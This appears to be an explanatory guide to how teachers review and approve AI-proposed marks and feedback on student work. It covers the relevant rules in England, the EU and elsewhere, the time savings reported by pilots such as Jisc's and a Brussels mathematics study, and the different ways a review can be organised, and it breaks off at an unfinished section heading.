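# Teacher review of AI marking: how oversight and approval work, and how time savings can erode them

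## How AI marking works and where the teacher comes in

In AI marking, an AI system proposes a mark, written comments, or both on a student's work. Teachers and lecturers use it on homework, short written answers and essays. Some testing bodies have used older forms of it for years. In *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for England's exams regulator Ofqual, Williamson notes that automated essay scoring is well established in the GRE, an admissions test for American graduate schools, and TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers.

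Most policies call for a teacher to check the AI's proposal before it reaches the student. This is usually called having a human in the loop, which means that a person must act before the AI's output takes effect. The term covers both a lecturer who rereads every essay and one who clicks "next" fifty times without rereading any.

A mark places the work on a scale, while comments tell the student what was good or bad about it and what to do next. A system can be useful for one and poor at the other. Tian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work*, followed 19 school teachers in Washington state who tried an AI marking platform with their classes. Many teachers liked the comments as a first draft but distrusted the marks. One had set a marine biology assessment worth 10 points and found that the AI had scored some students out of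 20. Others found that the AI "took points off for things not in the rubric". Among the 13 teachers who returned a survey, however, 42% did not find the comments useful, and 18% called them incorrect or misleading.

How much a marking error matters also depends on what the work is for. Teachers mark formative work to help the student improve, while summative work counts towards a grade or qualification. If somebody notices a bad comment on a practice essay, the teacher can correct it in the next lesson, but a student may lose a university place because of a wrong mark on a final exam.

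### One essay, from submission to release

*The risks of letting AI mark assessments and give feedback* (Copeland, 2026) gives the example of an instructor who sets a 1,500-word economics essay for a class of 50.

The AI's mark depends first on the mark scheme (in the United States, the rubric), which is set before the student starts writing. For a one-word answer, the scheme can list what to accept. A points-based scheme gives credit for each required element that the marker finds. Essays more often have a levels-based scheme, which describes work at each level, from weaker to stronger, and gives each level a range of marks. The marker picks the level that fits best, then chooses an exact mark within it. Some platforms will also draft the scheme. Over 60% of the teachers whom Tian and colleagues surveyed could use the AI's rubric in class, mostly with minor changes. Writing or checking the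 scheme is the teacher's first chance to affect the result, and it is easy to neglect even though a vague line in the scheme affects every essay.

Once the student submits the essay, the system can use typed text as it stands. A handwritten essay must first be scanned and transcribed by handwriting recognition software, and Williamson warns that software built on language models can "correct" apparent errors or replace a word with a more common one. The AI may then mark a slightly better essay than the one the student wrote. A teacher who checks only the transcript will miss this, so the teacher needs to see the original too.

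Next the system proposes a mark, perhaps one for each criterion, and drafts comments. It may also give reasons for the mark or a confidence score. Neither guarantees that the mark is right, because the reasons a language model gives may not match the process that produced its answer, and its confidence scores are not always accurate.

The teacher reviews AI marking by reading the student's work and checking the AI's mark or comments against it. The effort this takes depends on the task. A teacher can check that a pupil wrote "oxygen" by glancing at the answer line. To review an essay, the teacher has to judge its meaning, structure, accuracy and logic, using subject knowledge and experience. The same essay may also have several legitimate marks, so the teacher is often deciding whether the AI's mark is defensible. In a teacher-first review, the teacher judges the essay before seeing the AI's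 output. In an AI-first review, the teacher sees the output before or while reading the essay.

Approval releases the mark or comment to the student, whether or not the teacher has really reviewed it. On most screens, the teacher approves by clicking, and a record of the click does not show that anyone read the essay. Williamson cites an argument from legal research that if a person accepts the AI's decision without challenging it, the AI is still the decision-maker, even if an employer told the person to work that way.

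Students can still object after the marks are released. One English teacher in Washington had students ask why such positive feedback came with such a low score. An objection is a last chance to change the result, but it depends on the student noticing the problem and being willing to raise it.

On the Washington platform, teachers could let students see the AI's comments and resubmit their work before the teacher had reviewed anything. This may be reasonable for formative work because students get help immediately, but they may act on a bad comment before the teacher sees it.

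Three terms describe what can go wrong at the review stage:

- Anchoring is the pull of a suggested number on a person's own judgement, whoever suggested it. A colleague's pencilled 62 can do it as well as a machine's.
- Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with less scrutiny than it needs.
- Rubber-stamping is approving AI output without a review capable of changing it.

Two measures help show whether reviewers are really checking the AI's marking. The override rate is the share of AI marks or comments that reviewers change. The catch rate is the share of wrong ones that they correct. Suppose the AI gets 10 of the 50 economics essays wrong, and the lecturer changes 10 marks, but only four of those changes correct a wrong mark. The override rate is 20%, which looks healthy, but the catch rate is 40%, and the other six changes replaced marks that were fine. Any platform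 that logs changes can report an override rate, but to work out a catch rate, someone has to establish separately which marks were wrong.

### The kinds of system

The older kind of marking engine is trained on answers that examiners have already marked. Developers turn each answer into a set of measurements, such as length or complexity of vocabulary, and fit a model that predicts the examiners' marks from them. In the simplest versions, an expert can follow the whole calculation. Later versions use deep neural networks, which derive their own measurements from the text, and even their designers cannot trace how an essay turns into a mark. In both cases, the human judgement comes from the marked examples, along with any bias in them. A model can also match examiners' marks partly by relying on features that earn no credit in the mark scheme, such as essay length. These engines usually need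 training for each question, which is awkward for public exams in England, where questions are generally new each time and almost never tried out beforehand.

General language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot, need no marked examples. The teacher or the platform supplies the essay, the mark scheme and an instruction to mark, sometimes with a few sample answers. One system can serve any subject and any question, but the same essay can get a different mark on a second run, even when the model's settings are chosen to minimise variation. Providers also update their models, sometimes without announcing it, so a school's trial in September may be a poor guide to the system it is using in May. Teachers are more likely to have this kind of AI to hand than any other. Wespieser's *From novelty to normal*, which drew on surveys of teachers in England from late 2025, found that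 most still relied on general-purpose tools, despite the growing number of specialist ones.

Some tools reuse a teacher's own earlier comments. *The Practicalities of Keeping the Human in the Loop*, from Jisc, the UK's digital agency for further and higher education, describes a pilot of one such tool, Graide, in colleges and universities. Graide does not use a large language model. The teacher comments on some of the work, and the software looks for patterns linking features of that work to the comments. It then recommends a comment when similar work turns up, and the teacher checks whether the comment fits. Researchers have long used a related method for marks, where the software matches a new short answer to one that a person has already marked. This works well when the marks depend on particular concepts being present. Unusual essays are harder because there may be nothing similar to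 match them to. The software can also repeat a teacher's early mistake in its recommendations.

### The jobs an AI system can take on

The same AI system can be used at different points in the marking process, and how much a person can change depends on where it is used. Williamson sets out the main options for marks.

When the AI is the first marker, it proposes a mark and people check it afterwards. If they check every script, Williamson sees no gain in efficiency and a risk that they will anchor on the AI's mark or review it uncritically. Checking a sample saves time, but when a bad mark turns up, it is unclear whether everything has to be re-marked. A third option is to send people only the scripts that the AI is likely to handle badly. Some students then get a human marker and others a machine, and the two will in practice apply slightly different criteria on all but the most clear-cut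 questions. Ofqual's rules do not allow AI to be the sole marker, with no person judging the work, for the qualifications it regulates.

When the AI is the second marker, it and a person both mark the essay, and if their marks differ widely, the essay goes to another person. The first person never sees the AI's mark, so it cannot anchor their judgement. Some designs average or add the two marks. In others, the AI marks some of the assessment objectives and a person marks the rest, which requires care to avoid giving credit twice for the same thing.

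The AI can also check human marking. The person's mark stands unless something prompts a second look. A large discrepancy between the two marks might lead to a re-mark, or to more training for a marker whose marks keep drifting. Ofqual is particularly supportive of work on this use. Of all the arrangements for marks, it leaves the most work to the human marker, so it saves the least marking time.

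Finally, the AI can draft comments while the teacher decides the mark. The teacher then sees no suggested mark, but the comments may still influence the decision. Jisc's pilot found that a full, confident-looking evaluation could steer the educators who were meant to be reviewing it.

### Why institutions adopt it, and how many teachers use it

The first reason to use AI for marking is to reduce teachers' workload. In Copeland's example, the instructor reads 1,500 words and writes 200 for each of 50 students, which comes to 85,000 words for a single assignment, nearly the length of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Speed also matters to students. The English teacher in Washington usually took two to three weeks to return written work. Exam boards also have to pay for marking and find enough experts to do it. Williamson names efficiency as the most common motive and also lists consistency and perceived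 fairness. The case for consistency is stronger for the older trained engines, which give the same response the same mark every time, than for general language models, which may not.

Marking is still one of the less common uses of AI in schools. More than 9,000 teachers in English state schools answered questions about AI in the National Education Union's *State of education* survey in February 2026. Three quarters used it for their work, but only 7% used it for marking. Among secondary teachers the figure was 10%, up from 6% a year earlier. Kenney, in *AI use ‘cuts teacher workload but not hours worked’, study suggests*, reported a similar result from a YouGov poll of 1,033 UK teachers in June 2026. Eight in ten used AI, and 8% of those users marked or graded with it, or about 6% of all teachers. The OECD's *Teaching for today’s world* reported that 26% of lower secondary teachers who used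 AI assessed or graded work with it, based on an international survey in 2024. Only about one in three teachers used AI at all, so the share of all teachers was probably near 9%.

Once a class has a platform, it can depend heavily on AI marking, which averages like these don't show. In the median Washington classroom, the AI scored 92% of the work students submitted.

For universities, the evidence comes from records of AI use. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, analysed about 74,000 conversations from May and June 2025 that it linked to higher education staff. About 7% concerned assessing students. In 48.9% of the grading-related conversations, the user largely handed the task to Claude instead of working through it with the model. Anthropic could not tell how much Claude's responses shaped the marks and feedback that students received.

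In a Gallup survey of 2,069 American public school teachers in February and March 2026, 58% had no guidance from their school, formal or informal, on using AI for grading and feedback (Ash and Senseman, *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use*). Just over half of those with guidance said it neither encouraged nor discouraged the practice.

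## What the rules require of the human marker

Before setting up a review, a school, college or university has to decide which parts of the marking the AI may do and which a person must do. The law already settles some of this, depending on the country and what the mark counts towards. Hardly any specific rules apply to a history teacher in Leeds who puts practice essays through a chatbot, but when the same teacher marks A-level coursework, the exam boards require them to read all of it.

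### Exams and qualifications in England

Ofqual oversees some 240 awarding organisations, which set qualifications and issue about 11 million certificates a year. In September 2023 it wrote to all of them to confirm that using AI as the sole marker of students' work does not comply with its regulations. Ofqual (2024) gave its reasons the following April in *Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence in the qualifications sector*. Its rules require human judgement in marking decisions, and it also feared that bias, inaccuracy and a lack of transparency about how the AI awards marks could make the system unfair. A more accurate AI would address some of the concerns about fairness but would not meet the requirement for human judgement, so Ofqual would have to change its position before AI could be the sole marker.

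Ofqual's *Using AI in marking*, a January 2026 blog post, gives another reason for requiring a human marker. Students in England can challenge an exam mark and have it reviewed. If an AI produced the mark and its explanation is unreliable, the exam board may be unable to give the student a dependable justification. Williamson's working paper, published the same day, adds a longer-term concern that fewer teachers would gain experience as examiners.

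The requirement for a person rests on Ofqual's definition of an assessor: "A person who undertakes marking or the review of marking." Gateway Qualifications, an awarding organisation, quotes this definition in *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners' work* (2023), a notice to the schools and colleges it works with. The assessor uses a set of criteria to judge what level the student has reached. Because the definition covers reviewing as well as marking, having a second AI check the first does not meet the requirement. Gateway applies the rule to work that schools and colleges mark themselves, including assessments they devised, and to their internal quality assurance.

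Ofqual counts only some automated marking as AI. In the 2024 paper, it followed a government definition of AI as adaptive, meaning it can go beyond the purpose its designers gave it, and autonomous, meaning it can make decisions without a person. This definition excludes computer marking that must follow a matrix experts have fixed in advance, as in a multiple-choice test, but clearly covers a language model marking an essay. Older engines that learn from examiners' marks are harder to classify, because people may choose the features but the software works out how much each one counts. An awarding organisation that wants to use one can ask Ofqual's innovation service, which advises on how new ideas fit the rules.

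Ofqual has not said how much a person must do before the AI stops being the sole marker. Williamson wrote that AI as a "sole or primary marker" would not comply, which is wider than the phrase "sole mechanism" used elsewhere in the paper and in the blog post. Under the wider wording, an exam board could not let AI mark every script and have examiners check only a sample. Yet Williamson also treated the type and degree of human involvement needed for accountability as an open regulatory question. At one extreme, experts would monitor only the statistics of the AI's marks and never look at an individual script, and it is unresolved whether that puts a human in the loop in any useful sense. An exam board planning anything less than a person's judgement on every script would be wise to get Ofqual's view first.

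Ofqual's rules also limit who the human marker can be. Its general conditions require that assessors understand the criteria and that the criteria are applied accurately and consistently. A human reviewer who reads the whole script but doesn't know the mark scheme falls short of that requirement.

Ofqual published a new version of its policy paper on 16 July 2026, which puts more emphasis on helping awarding organisations to innovate but keeps the existing position. BATOD's *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*, a notice from the association for teachers of deaf children, includes the assurance that "our regulatory approach remains the same". The assessment company RM, which is adding AI marking to its platform, welcomed the change of tone. In *The implications of Ofqual’s AI policy update for digital assessment*, RM takes the view that the debate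 has moved on from whether AI has a place in assessment. Even so, RM describes its product as combining AI with human involvement, and expects some countries to adopt AI marking faster than Ofqual's requirements would allow.

### Coursework that teachers mark

For coursework, the Joint Council for Qualifications (JCQ), which represents the largest exam boards in the UK, has gone further than Ofqual. Under JCQ's *AI Use in Assessments* (2025), a school may let its teachers use AI to help with marking after considering data privacy, but may not leave the marking to the AI alone. A teacher or other assessor must go through every piece of work in full and decide what mark it deserves, regardless of the AI's mark. That person remains responsible for the mark given.

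This answers most of what Ofqual leaves open. A teacher cannot read only a sample of the folders, or only those on which the AI reported low confidence, or read the AI's summary instead of the coursework. The teacher may still use the AI for a second opinion or for help with wording, but must do all the reading, which takes much of the time. A school that buys a marking platform to save hours on coursework should take this into account before it signs the contract.

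The rule is looser on how the teacher arrives at the mark. JCQ's paragraph on AI marking does not require the teacher to review the work before seeing the AI's mark. If the AI proposes 14 out of 20 and the teacher sees that number, reads the whole folder and settles on 14, the teacher has complied, even though the AI's mark may have anchored their judgement. The paragraph also doesn't call for a record that the teacher read the work, although the same document calls for clear records where a student's own use of AI has affected the mark. A school that wants to be able to answer an appeal will have to create that record itself.

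The head of the school or college is responsible for having arrangements to ensure that marking follows the awarding body's instructions, so the responsibility doesn't fall on the individual teacher alone. JCQ also requires schools to make teachers aware that they must not use AI as the sole marker. Awarding bodies can add their own conditions, for instance on training. The edition quoted here dates from 30 April 2025 and was still on JCQ's website in July 2026. Schools should check for a newer one before each round of coursework.

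### University exams

Ofqual does not regulate degrees, and no equivalent of the JCQ rule covers them. The Office for Students, England's university regulator, expects assessments to measure students' knowledge and skills reliably and can impose sanctions on universities that fall short, as EconoTimes' *England Regulator Urges Universities to Make AI-Era Grades Reliable* reported in November 2026. This requirement concerns the quality of the result, so a university could break it even if humans did all the marking.

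The law on student complaints gives a more specific reason to keep an academic involved. Section 12 of the Higher Education Act 2004 bars the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), which handles student complaints in England and Wales, from considering a complaint to the extent that it concerns academic judgement. The OIA therefore cannot consider a student's argument that an essay marked 58 deserved a 65 on its merits. It defines academic judgement as a judgement on a matter where an academic expert's opinion is essential, and says a decision does not qualify merely because an academic made it.

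Jim Dickinson argues in Wonkhe's *AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card* (2026) that AI marking puts this protection at risk. The protection assumes that an expert looked at the work and formed a view. The OIA can look into whether anyone did, since that is a question of fact, and into whether the process was fair. A university that tells students its academics sign off AI marks may have to explain what the academics did before signing off.

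This argument is about how future complaints could develop, and the nearest case in the article was decided in the university's favour. An MBA student complained that AI had written the feedback on their dissertation, which the provider denied. An AI detection tool had indicated AI use, but the OIA accepted that the marker's own description of the marking could reasonably count for more. Dickinson argues that the marker's account would be different if AI were officially part of the process, which seems right. "I read it and gave it 58" is a much better answer to a complaint than "the system gave it 58 and I saw no reason to disagree", and a university can find out in advance which of these its lecturers would have to give.

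### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose, and most AI marking falls into its high-risk class. Point 3(b) of Annex III, which lists the high-risk uses, covers systems intended to evaluate learning outcomes at any level of education, including when the results are used to steer a student's learning. It can therefore apply to formative marking as well as final exams, which makes the Act much broader than the English rules.

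A teacher's approval does not by itself take a system out of the high-risk class, because classification depends on the system's intended purpose. Article 6(3) exempts systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task or check a decision that a person has already made. Recital 53, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, gives the example of a tool that checks a teacher's finished marking and flags anything out of line with that teacher's usual pattern. Software that proposes a mark before the teacher has decided does not fit this example, because it is meant to influence the decision. Another exception, for preparatory tasks, suits software that transcribes handwriting better than an AI marker, though a company might try to claim it for proposed marks.

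The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, give examples of systems that should and should not count as high-risk. The Commission issued them for consultation and warned that the examples are not exhaustive, so a university choosing a platform should still ask the supplier how it classifies the product and why.

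The duties fall on two parties. Article 14 concerns the provider, usually the company that develops the system, which must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The person overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stay alert to automation bias. A screen with a large "accept" button and no easy way to enter a different mark would be hard to reconcile with these requirements.

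Article 26 requires the deployer, here the school or university, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The school or university must also tell students that it is using a high-risk system to make, or help make, decisions about them. If such a decision significantly affects a student, Article 86 gives the student a right to an explanation of the AI's part in it.

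These Articles do not require a teacher to read every essay. A university could probably comply even if its lecturers checked only some of the AI's marks, provided they were trained, could overrule the system and had enough time to do the job properly. The JCQ rule would forbid this arrangement for coursework, but JCQ's marking paragraph sets no requirements for the software's design, which the AI Act treats as half of the problem.

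A school that builds its marking procedure around a general chatbot could take on the provider's duties, which are much heavier than a deployer's, if the company behind the chatbot never intended it for marking. Under Article 25, anyone who changes the intended purpose of a general-purpose AI system so that it becomes high-risk takes on these duties.

Little of this binds schools yet. The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026). The delay did not change the duties on human oversight. The European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), shows the Act taking full effect in 2028. A platform bought now on a three-year contract will still be running when the oversight duties begin.

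### Data protection law

The EU's Court of Justice decided in the *Nowak* case in 2017 that exam answers and examiners' comments are personal data, so data protection law applies to marking. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has a legal effect on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. There are a few exceptions, including the person's explicit consent, but under most of them the person can still ask for a human to intervene and can contest the decision.

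The importance of the mark therefore matters under Article 22, although it did not affect the AI Act's classification. Guidance that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018 gives university admission as an example of a decision with a significant effect. A final exam mark that decides whether a student graduates probably qualifies too, but the mark on a practice essay hardly ever would. Under the same guidance, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

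The *SCHUFA* judgment, which the Court of Justice gave in December 2023, concerned a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. SCHUFA argued that its score was only preparation because banks made the final decision on each loan. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision where the bank drew strongly on it. By analogy, if lecturers nearly always adopt the AI's mark, that mark may be the decision, with the lecturer's approval coming too late to count. The comparison is inexact because SCHUFA was a separate company passing scores to banks, whereas a marking platform usually works on the university's behalf. A lecturer also has the student's whole essay available to judge, and one who actually reads it has a good argument that the comparison doesn't apply.

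The UK has since loosened its version of Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with new provisions that took effect in February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". Organisations may make significant decisions this way more freely than before, though stricter limits remain where the decision relies on sensitive data such as health information. They must tell the person affected about the decision and let them respond to it, obtain human intervention and contest it. Data protection law is therefore no longer a firm barrier to fully automated exam marks at British universities, but a student who receives one should be able to get a person to look at it. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement, so the test may become more precise.

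### Binding rules elsewhere

South Korea comes closest to the EU's approach. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, classifies the evaluation of school pupils as a high-impact use of AI and requires businesses that supply such systems to provide for human management and supervision. China's Personal Information Protection Law works more like the GDPR. Article 24 lets people demand an explanation of an automated decision that significantly affects their interests, and refuse one made by automated means alone.

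In the United States the rules vary by state, and not all of them require more human marking. For its 2024 state tests, Texas used an automated engine to score written answers and had people rescore about a quarter of them. Ofqual would be unlikely to accept this approach for a GCSE.

California has one of the more exact legal descriptions of a human reviewer. Its privacy regulations on automated decision-making, which businesses must comply with from January 2027, cover decisions about educational credentials such as diplomas. To count as involved, the person must know how to interpret the system's output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The regulations apply to larger for-profit businesses, so they could cover a private training company but not a public school. The description is still useful to schools because they can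 check each part of it.

### Four cases

In the first case, a teacher in England lets AI mark a practice essay and return it straight to the class. No rule described above forbids this, though the school's own policy might. In an EU country, from December 2027, the same teacher would probably be using a high-risk system, and the school would need a trained person to oversee it. The position could also change if the school uses practice marks in the predicted grades it sends to universities. The mark would then have consequences for the student, and should be reviewed with corresponding care.

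The rules are strictest for A level coursework, where the teacher must read the whole folder and determine the mark. If the teacher does this properly, the data protection question about automated decisions is largely settled too, because a person has made the decision. The school must still consider whether it may put a named pupil's work into the software.

English law gives universities more freedom in how they mark exams. A lecturer may see the AI's mark before marking the script, and a university could even automate the marking of a minor test. However, the university risks weakening its defence if a student complains. If a degree class depends on the exam, the university should be able to name an academic who read the script and formed a view of it. A French or Irish university would have to consider Article 22 of the GDPR now and the AI Act from the end of 2027.

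Clicking "approve" without reading is a problem under nearly all of these rules, though for different reasons. With coursework, the teacher has plainly broken the JCQ rule. For other work towards a regulated qualification, the AI has in effect been the sole marker. Ofqual has not settled how much human involvement is enough, but that does not excuse the teacher, because there was none. Under the AI Act, the institution is more responsible than the teacher, particularly if it allowed two minutes for a task that takes fifteen. But a logged click does not prove that the teacher read anything, so the rules can make an unread approval a breach without giving an exam board or head of department any way to notice it.

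| Rule | Practice essay | Coursework towards a qualification | University exam | Approved unread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ofqual: AI may not be sole marker (England) | Does not apply | A person's judgement is needed | Does not apply to degrees | Breach, if the work counts towards a regulated qualification |
| JCQ: rule for teacher-marked work | Does not apply | Teacher reads all of it and determines the mark | Does not apply | Clear breach for coursework |
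| Academic judgement (England and Wales) | Seldom matters | Does not apply to school coursework | AI allowed, but an expert should form a view | University may lose its protection from complaints about the mark |
| EU AI Act, from 2 December 2027 | Usually high-risk; trained person oversees the system | Usually high-risk; same oversight | Usually high-risk; same oversight | Institution exposed if it gave too little training, authority or support |
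| EU GDPR, Article 22 | Effect usually too small | Real human influence needed, unless an exception applies | Same as coursework if the mark has a significant effect | Probably a solely automated decision |
| UK data protection law | Effect usually too small | Automation possible with safeguards, but JCQ forbids it | Automation possible with safeguards | No meaningful involvement, so the safeguards apply if the effect is significant |

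## Ways to organise the teacher's review and the time each takes

The hours that AI marking saves depend mostly on how long the teacher spends reviewing each piece of work:

saving = 1 − (review time ÷ manual marking time)

A lecturer who marks 120 essays by hand at 15 minutes each needs 30 hours. If an AI proposes the marks and comments and the lecturer spends 10 minutes reviewing each essay, the job takes 20 hours, a saving of a third. If the lecturer only skims each essay for two minutes, it takes four hours, a saving of 87%.

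Suppose the essays and comments are as long as those in Copeland's example (1,500 and 200 words), and the lecturer reads 250 words a minute and writes 25. Marking by hand then takes 15 minutes, with six for reading, eight for writing comments and one for settling the mark. Because writing comments takes more than half of that time, AI drafts can save a useful amount even if the lecturer reads every essay in full. The 10-minute review allows six minutes for reading, one for the mark and three for checking and editing the draft comments. In two minutes, the lecturer could read only 500 words, a third of the essay, and would have no time left to check anything.

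The formula leaves out set-up time. Someone has to write a mark scheme that the AI can follow, test and correct it, and may also have to scan handwritten work. If that takes five hours, a lecturer who saves five minutes an essay needs 60 essays to recover the time. With 120 essays, set-up uses half of the 10 hours saved. A large course that sets the same assignment every year can spread the set-up time over many essays, but a teacher with a class of 28 and a new task each fortnight may never recover it.

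### The Jisc pilot

In 2025, Jisc began a pilot to learn whether AI could reduce the work of marking and feedback in a way that staff and students would accept. Staff and students at 38 colleges and universities used three specialist tools, Graide, Keath and TeacherMatic, according to Jisc's *New findings highlight the benefits of a collaborative approach to AI*. A second strand used custom assistants built on general-purpose AI such as ChatGPT. Jisc left most decisions to the participants, but required a human to oversee any AI marking of, or comments on, students' work. In March, Times Higher Education's *AI marking trial ‘not looking to replace humans’* (2026) reported that some universities had tried the tools on old assessments instead of current ones.

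The first findings came out in May 2026. Jisc gathered them from group sessions, feedback forms and individual conversations, so they show what problems participants ran into but not how often. Jisc saw a risk that the AI's feedback would steer educators' judgement, and another that educators would skim the work and the feedback and click "next".

Jisc found some logic in this, although it looked like a lack of diligence at first. The institutions wanted AI to reduce their workload, so they expected to be able to trust it with part of the job. If educators have to put significant effort into reviewing both the work and the feedback, "what is the purpose of using AI at all?"

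The objection is strongest when the AI only proposes a mark. The lecturer in the example above spends one minute of the 15 deciding the mark, so even a perfect suggestion saves only that minute unless the lecturer also stops reading the essay. The objection is weaker when the AI drafts comments, which take eight minutes to write, because a lecturer can hand over much of that work and still read everything.

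Tom Moule, Jisc's senior AI specialist, acknowledged in March that more oversight meant less time saved, and thought AI was "a long way off" playing a role in summative assessment. By May, he was describing a different benefit, saying in Times Higher Education's *Retaining human oversight of AI marking ‘complex’, trial finds* (2026) that AI might let academics give richer and quicker feedback for the same effort, and so "do more with the same". That may well be worthwhile, but a department that buys a tool to save time could get better feedback without saving any. Some institutions in the pilot saved time and used it to set extra practice tasks, according to Jisc's *Formative First* (2026). Their students got more feedback, but the educators' total workload may not have changed much.

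Jisc published a further report on 3 November 2026. Student Voice AI, a company that analyses student comments, gives the report's main conclusion in its post *Jisc’s pilot reflections favour formative uses of AI feedback* (2026): AI was most useful for limited tasks, such as expanding an educator's notes or structuring feedback, with the educator still making the judgement. These are mostly writing tasks, and the example suggests that writing is where the time goes.

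### AI-first review of every script

In this arrangement, the teacher sees each script alongside the AI's proposed mark, its reasons and any draft comments. The teacher reads the script, compares it with the mark scheme, and accepts or changes what the AI has proposed. This can satisfy JCQ's rule for coursework because a person sees every script. The review fails when the teacher reads the AI's reasons instead of the script, or reads the script only to find support for the proposed mark.

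The most carefully timed example comes from two undergraduate mathematics courses at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel. Vanhoyweghen, Holst and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop LLM Grading for Handwritten Mathematics Assessments*, used AI to mark six 10-minute tests that students sat in class, each with two handwritten exercises. The stakes were low, because all six tests together could add at most one point to a final grade out of 20.

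Staff scanned the answer sheets, and software cropped the scans to the answer boxes so that the AI received no names or student numbers. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 marked each answer five times, using a worked solution and a detailed mark scheme. The highest of the five scores became the provisional mark because the researchers thought it worse to mark a student too low than too high. A human grader received the image of the answer, all five scores, a warning if the scores differed, and the AI's reasoning. The grader accepted or overruled every provisional mark before release.

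In the timing study, AI-assisted marking took 23.3% less time on average than marking by hand. The study used six experienced graders and six questions. Two graders marked 30 answers to each question, both by hand and with the AI's help. One started by hand and the other with the AI, so that practice would not favour either method. They warmed up on 15 other answers so that the results would not include time spent learning the mark scheme.

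That average is uncertain because its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.1% to 40.5%, so the true saving could be almost nothing or large. The paper's introduction gives a figure of about 16%. Individual results ranged from 42% faster to 32% slower. The two graders who were clearly slower with the AI had both used it first, while every grader who started by hand was faster with the AI, though one only barely. A department should therefore expect a slow first batch and judge the system on later ones.

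The researchers compared the AI method with marking on screen, which already avoided some paperwork, so the saving over marking on paper could be larger. But they timed only the marking itself, and the mark schemes took a lot of work. One early version gave four points out of 10 for "factoring correctly" in a question about limits, and the AI awarded them for any factorisation it found, even one that did nothing to solve the problem. The team learned to break solutions into small steps worth two or three points each and to list the acceptable alternatives. That is feasible for a 10-minute calculus test but much harder for a history essay, and the researchers warn that the results may not carry over to more open-ended work.

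The graders' marks were also closer to the AI's than two people's marks usually were to each other, which could mean that the AI made the graders more consistent or that it anchored them.

Queen Mary University of London has reported a much bigger saving from its own tool, 50–60% of marking time. Its *Delivering rubric-aligned real-time feedback with EduMark AI* stresses that staff keep complete oversight of marks and feedback. However, the university's *EduMark AI* describes the pilot as "shadow marking", in which the AI and educators marked the same anonymised work at the same time and the educators assessed how much time was saved. The figure may therefore not include all the time needed to review the AI's output before release. The Brussels result is a safer basis for planning because the graders there were timed while doing the review.

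In the survey that Kenney reported, half of teachers felt that AI had lightened their workload, but only a third were working fewer hours as a result, and one in 10 said AI had given them more to do. These answers cover all uses of AI, and since few teachers use it for marking, they mostly reflect other tasks.

### Teacher-first review

In a teacher-first review, the teacher reads the work, makes notes and ideally records a mark before opening the AI's output. In Jisc's version, called dual marking, the teacher notes what stands out in the student's work, then reads the AI's first draft of the feedback critically and gives the AI notes on both the work and the draft. The AI uses these notes to write a second draft. Staff can do this in TeacherMatic or build an assistant that follows the same steps.

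In Jisc's approach, the educator concentrates on how well the piece works as a whole, while the AI goes through the marking criteria one by one and writes the detailed feedback. This saves time if the educator would otherwise have written those comments. But because the AI does most of the checking against the criteria, the educator still has to notice if it has given credit for something that isn't in the work.

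In a simpler version, the marker judges the work and the AI only writes up the feedback. In *Feedback with AI*, a guide for university staff, the marker writes short notes such as "weak intro" or "good use of data" and pastes them into a chatbot with the task and the marking criteria. The marker asks for clear, supportive feedback of under 200 words, grouped by criterion, then edits the result. The marker also decides the grade.

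The main advantage of both versions is that the teacher forms an opinion before the AI can influence it, and the notes are evidence of that opinion. If a student complains, the university could use the notes to show that an academic had read the work. The notes also make it easier to spot an invented comment. If the marker wrote "missing analysis" and the AI writes two sentences about the student's weak grasp of inflation, the marker can see that the point about inflation wasn't in the notes.

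A teacher in a hurry can easily undermine this arrangement by looking at the AI's output first and writing matching notes afterwards. Software can prevent this by hiding the output until the teacher has saved a mark and some notes, but a teacher could still read only the introduction and type a few words to unlock it. If the teacher changes the mark after seeing the AI's, the system should keep both marks and the reason for the change, because otherwise the final record looks the same as that of an AI-first review.

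### AI as a second marker

When the AI is a second marker, work goes to another person if the AI's mark and the teacher's differ by more than an agreed limit. That person should see neither mark. Sending the work back to the teacher with the AI's mark attached would take less time, but the second look would then be an AI-first review.

*Assessing Instructor-AI Cooperation for Grading Essay-Type Questions in an Introductory Sociology Course* (2025) supports roughly this use of AI. In the study, GPT models transcribed and scored 70 handwritten exams. Their scores correlated strongly with the human grader's, especially when the models had template answers, but discrepancies remained. The study therefore recommends using AI as a "second grader" that flags inconsistencies for review.

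The check will be more useful for strong and weak essays than for those in the middle. The University of Cambridge describes research in which AI systems pulled marks towards the middle. On average, every system scored essays that people had marked at 75 several points lower, and those marked at 50 several points higher. AI and human marks agreed most often between the upper 50s and low 60s.

Suppose a university has a second person re-mark any essay where the lecturer's and the AI's marks differ by more than eight points. A lecturer gives 62 to an essay that deserves 72, and the AI gives it 65. The marks are only three points apart, so nobody reads the essay again. Another lecturer correctly gives an essay 78, the AI gives it 68, and the university pays someone to confirm the first mark. A lower limit would catch more of the lecturers' mistakes but create more of these unnecessary re-marks.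 Before choosing a limit, the university could run the AI over last year's double-marked essays and count how many known errors each limit would have caught.

This arrangement takes more time than ordinary marking by one person, because someone still marks everything by hand and someone else re-marks the flagged work. It saves time only where a university already pays for two human markers.

### Referring only the doubtful scripts

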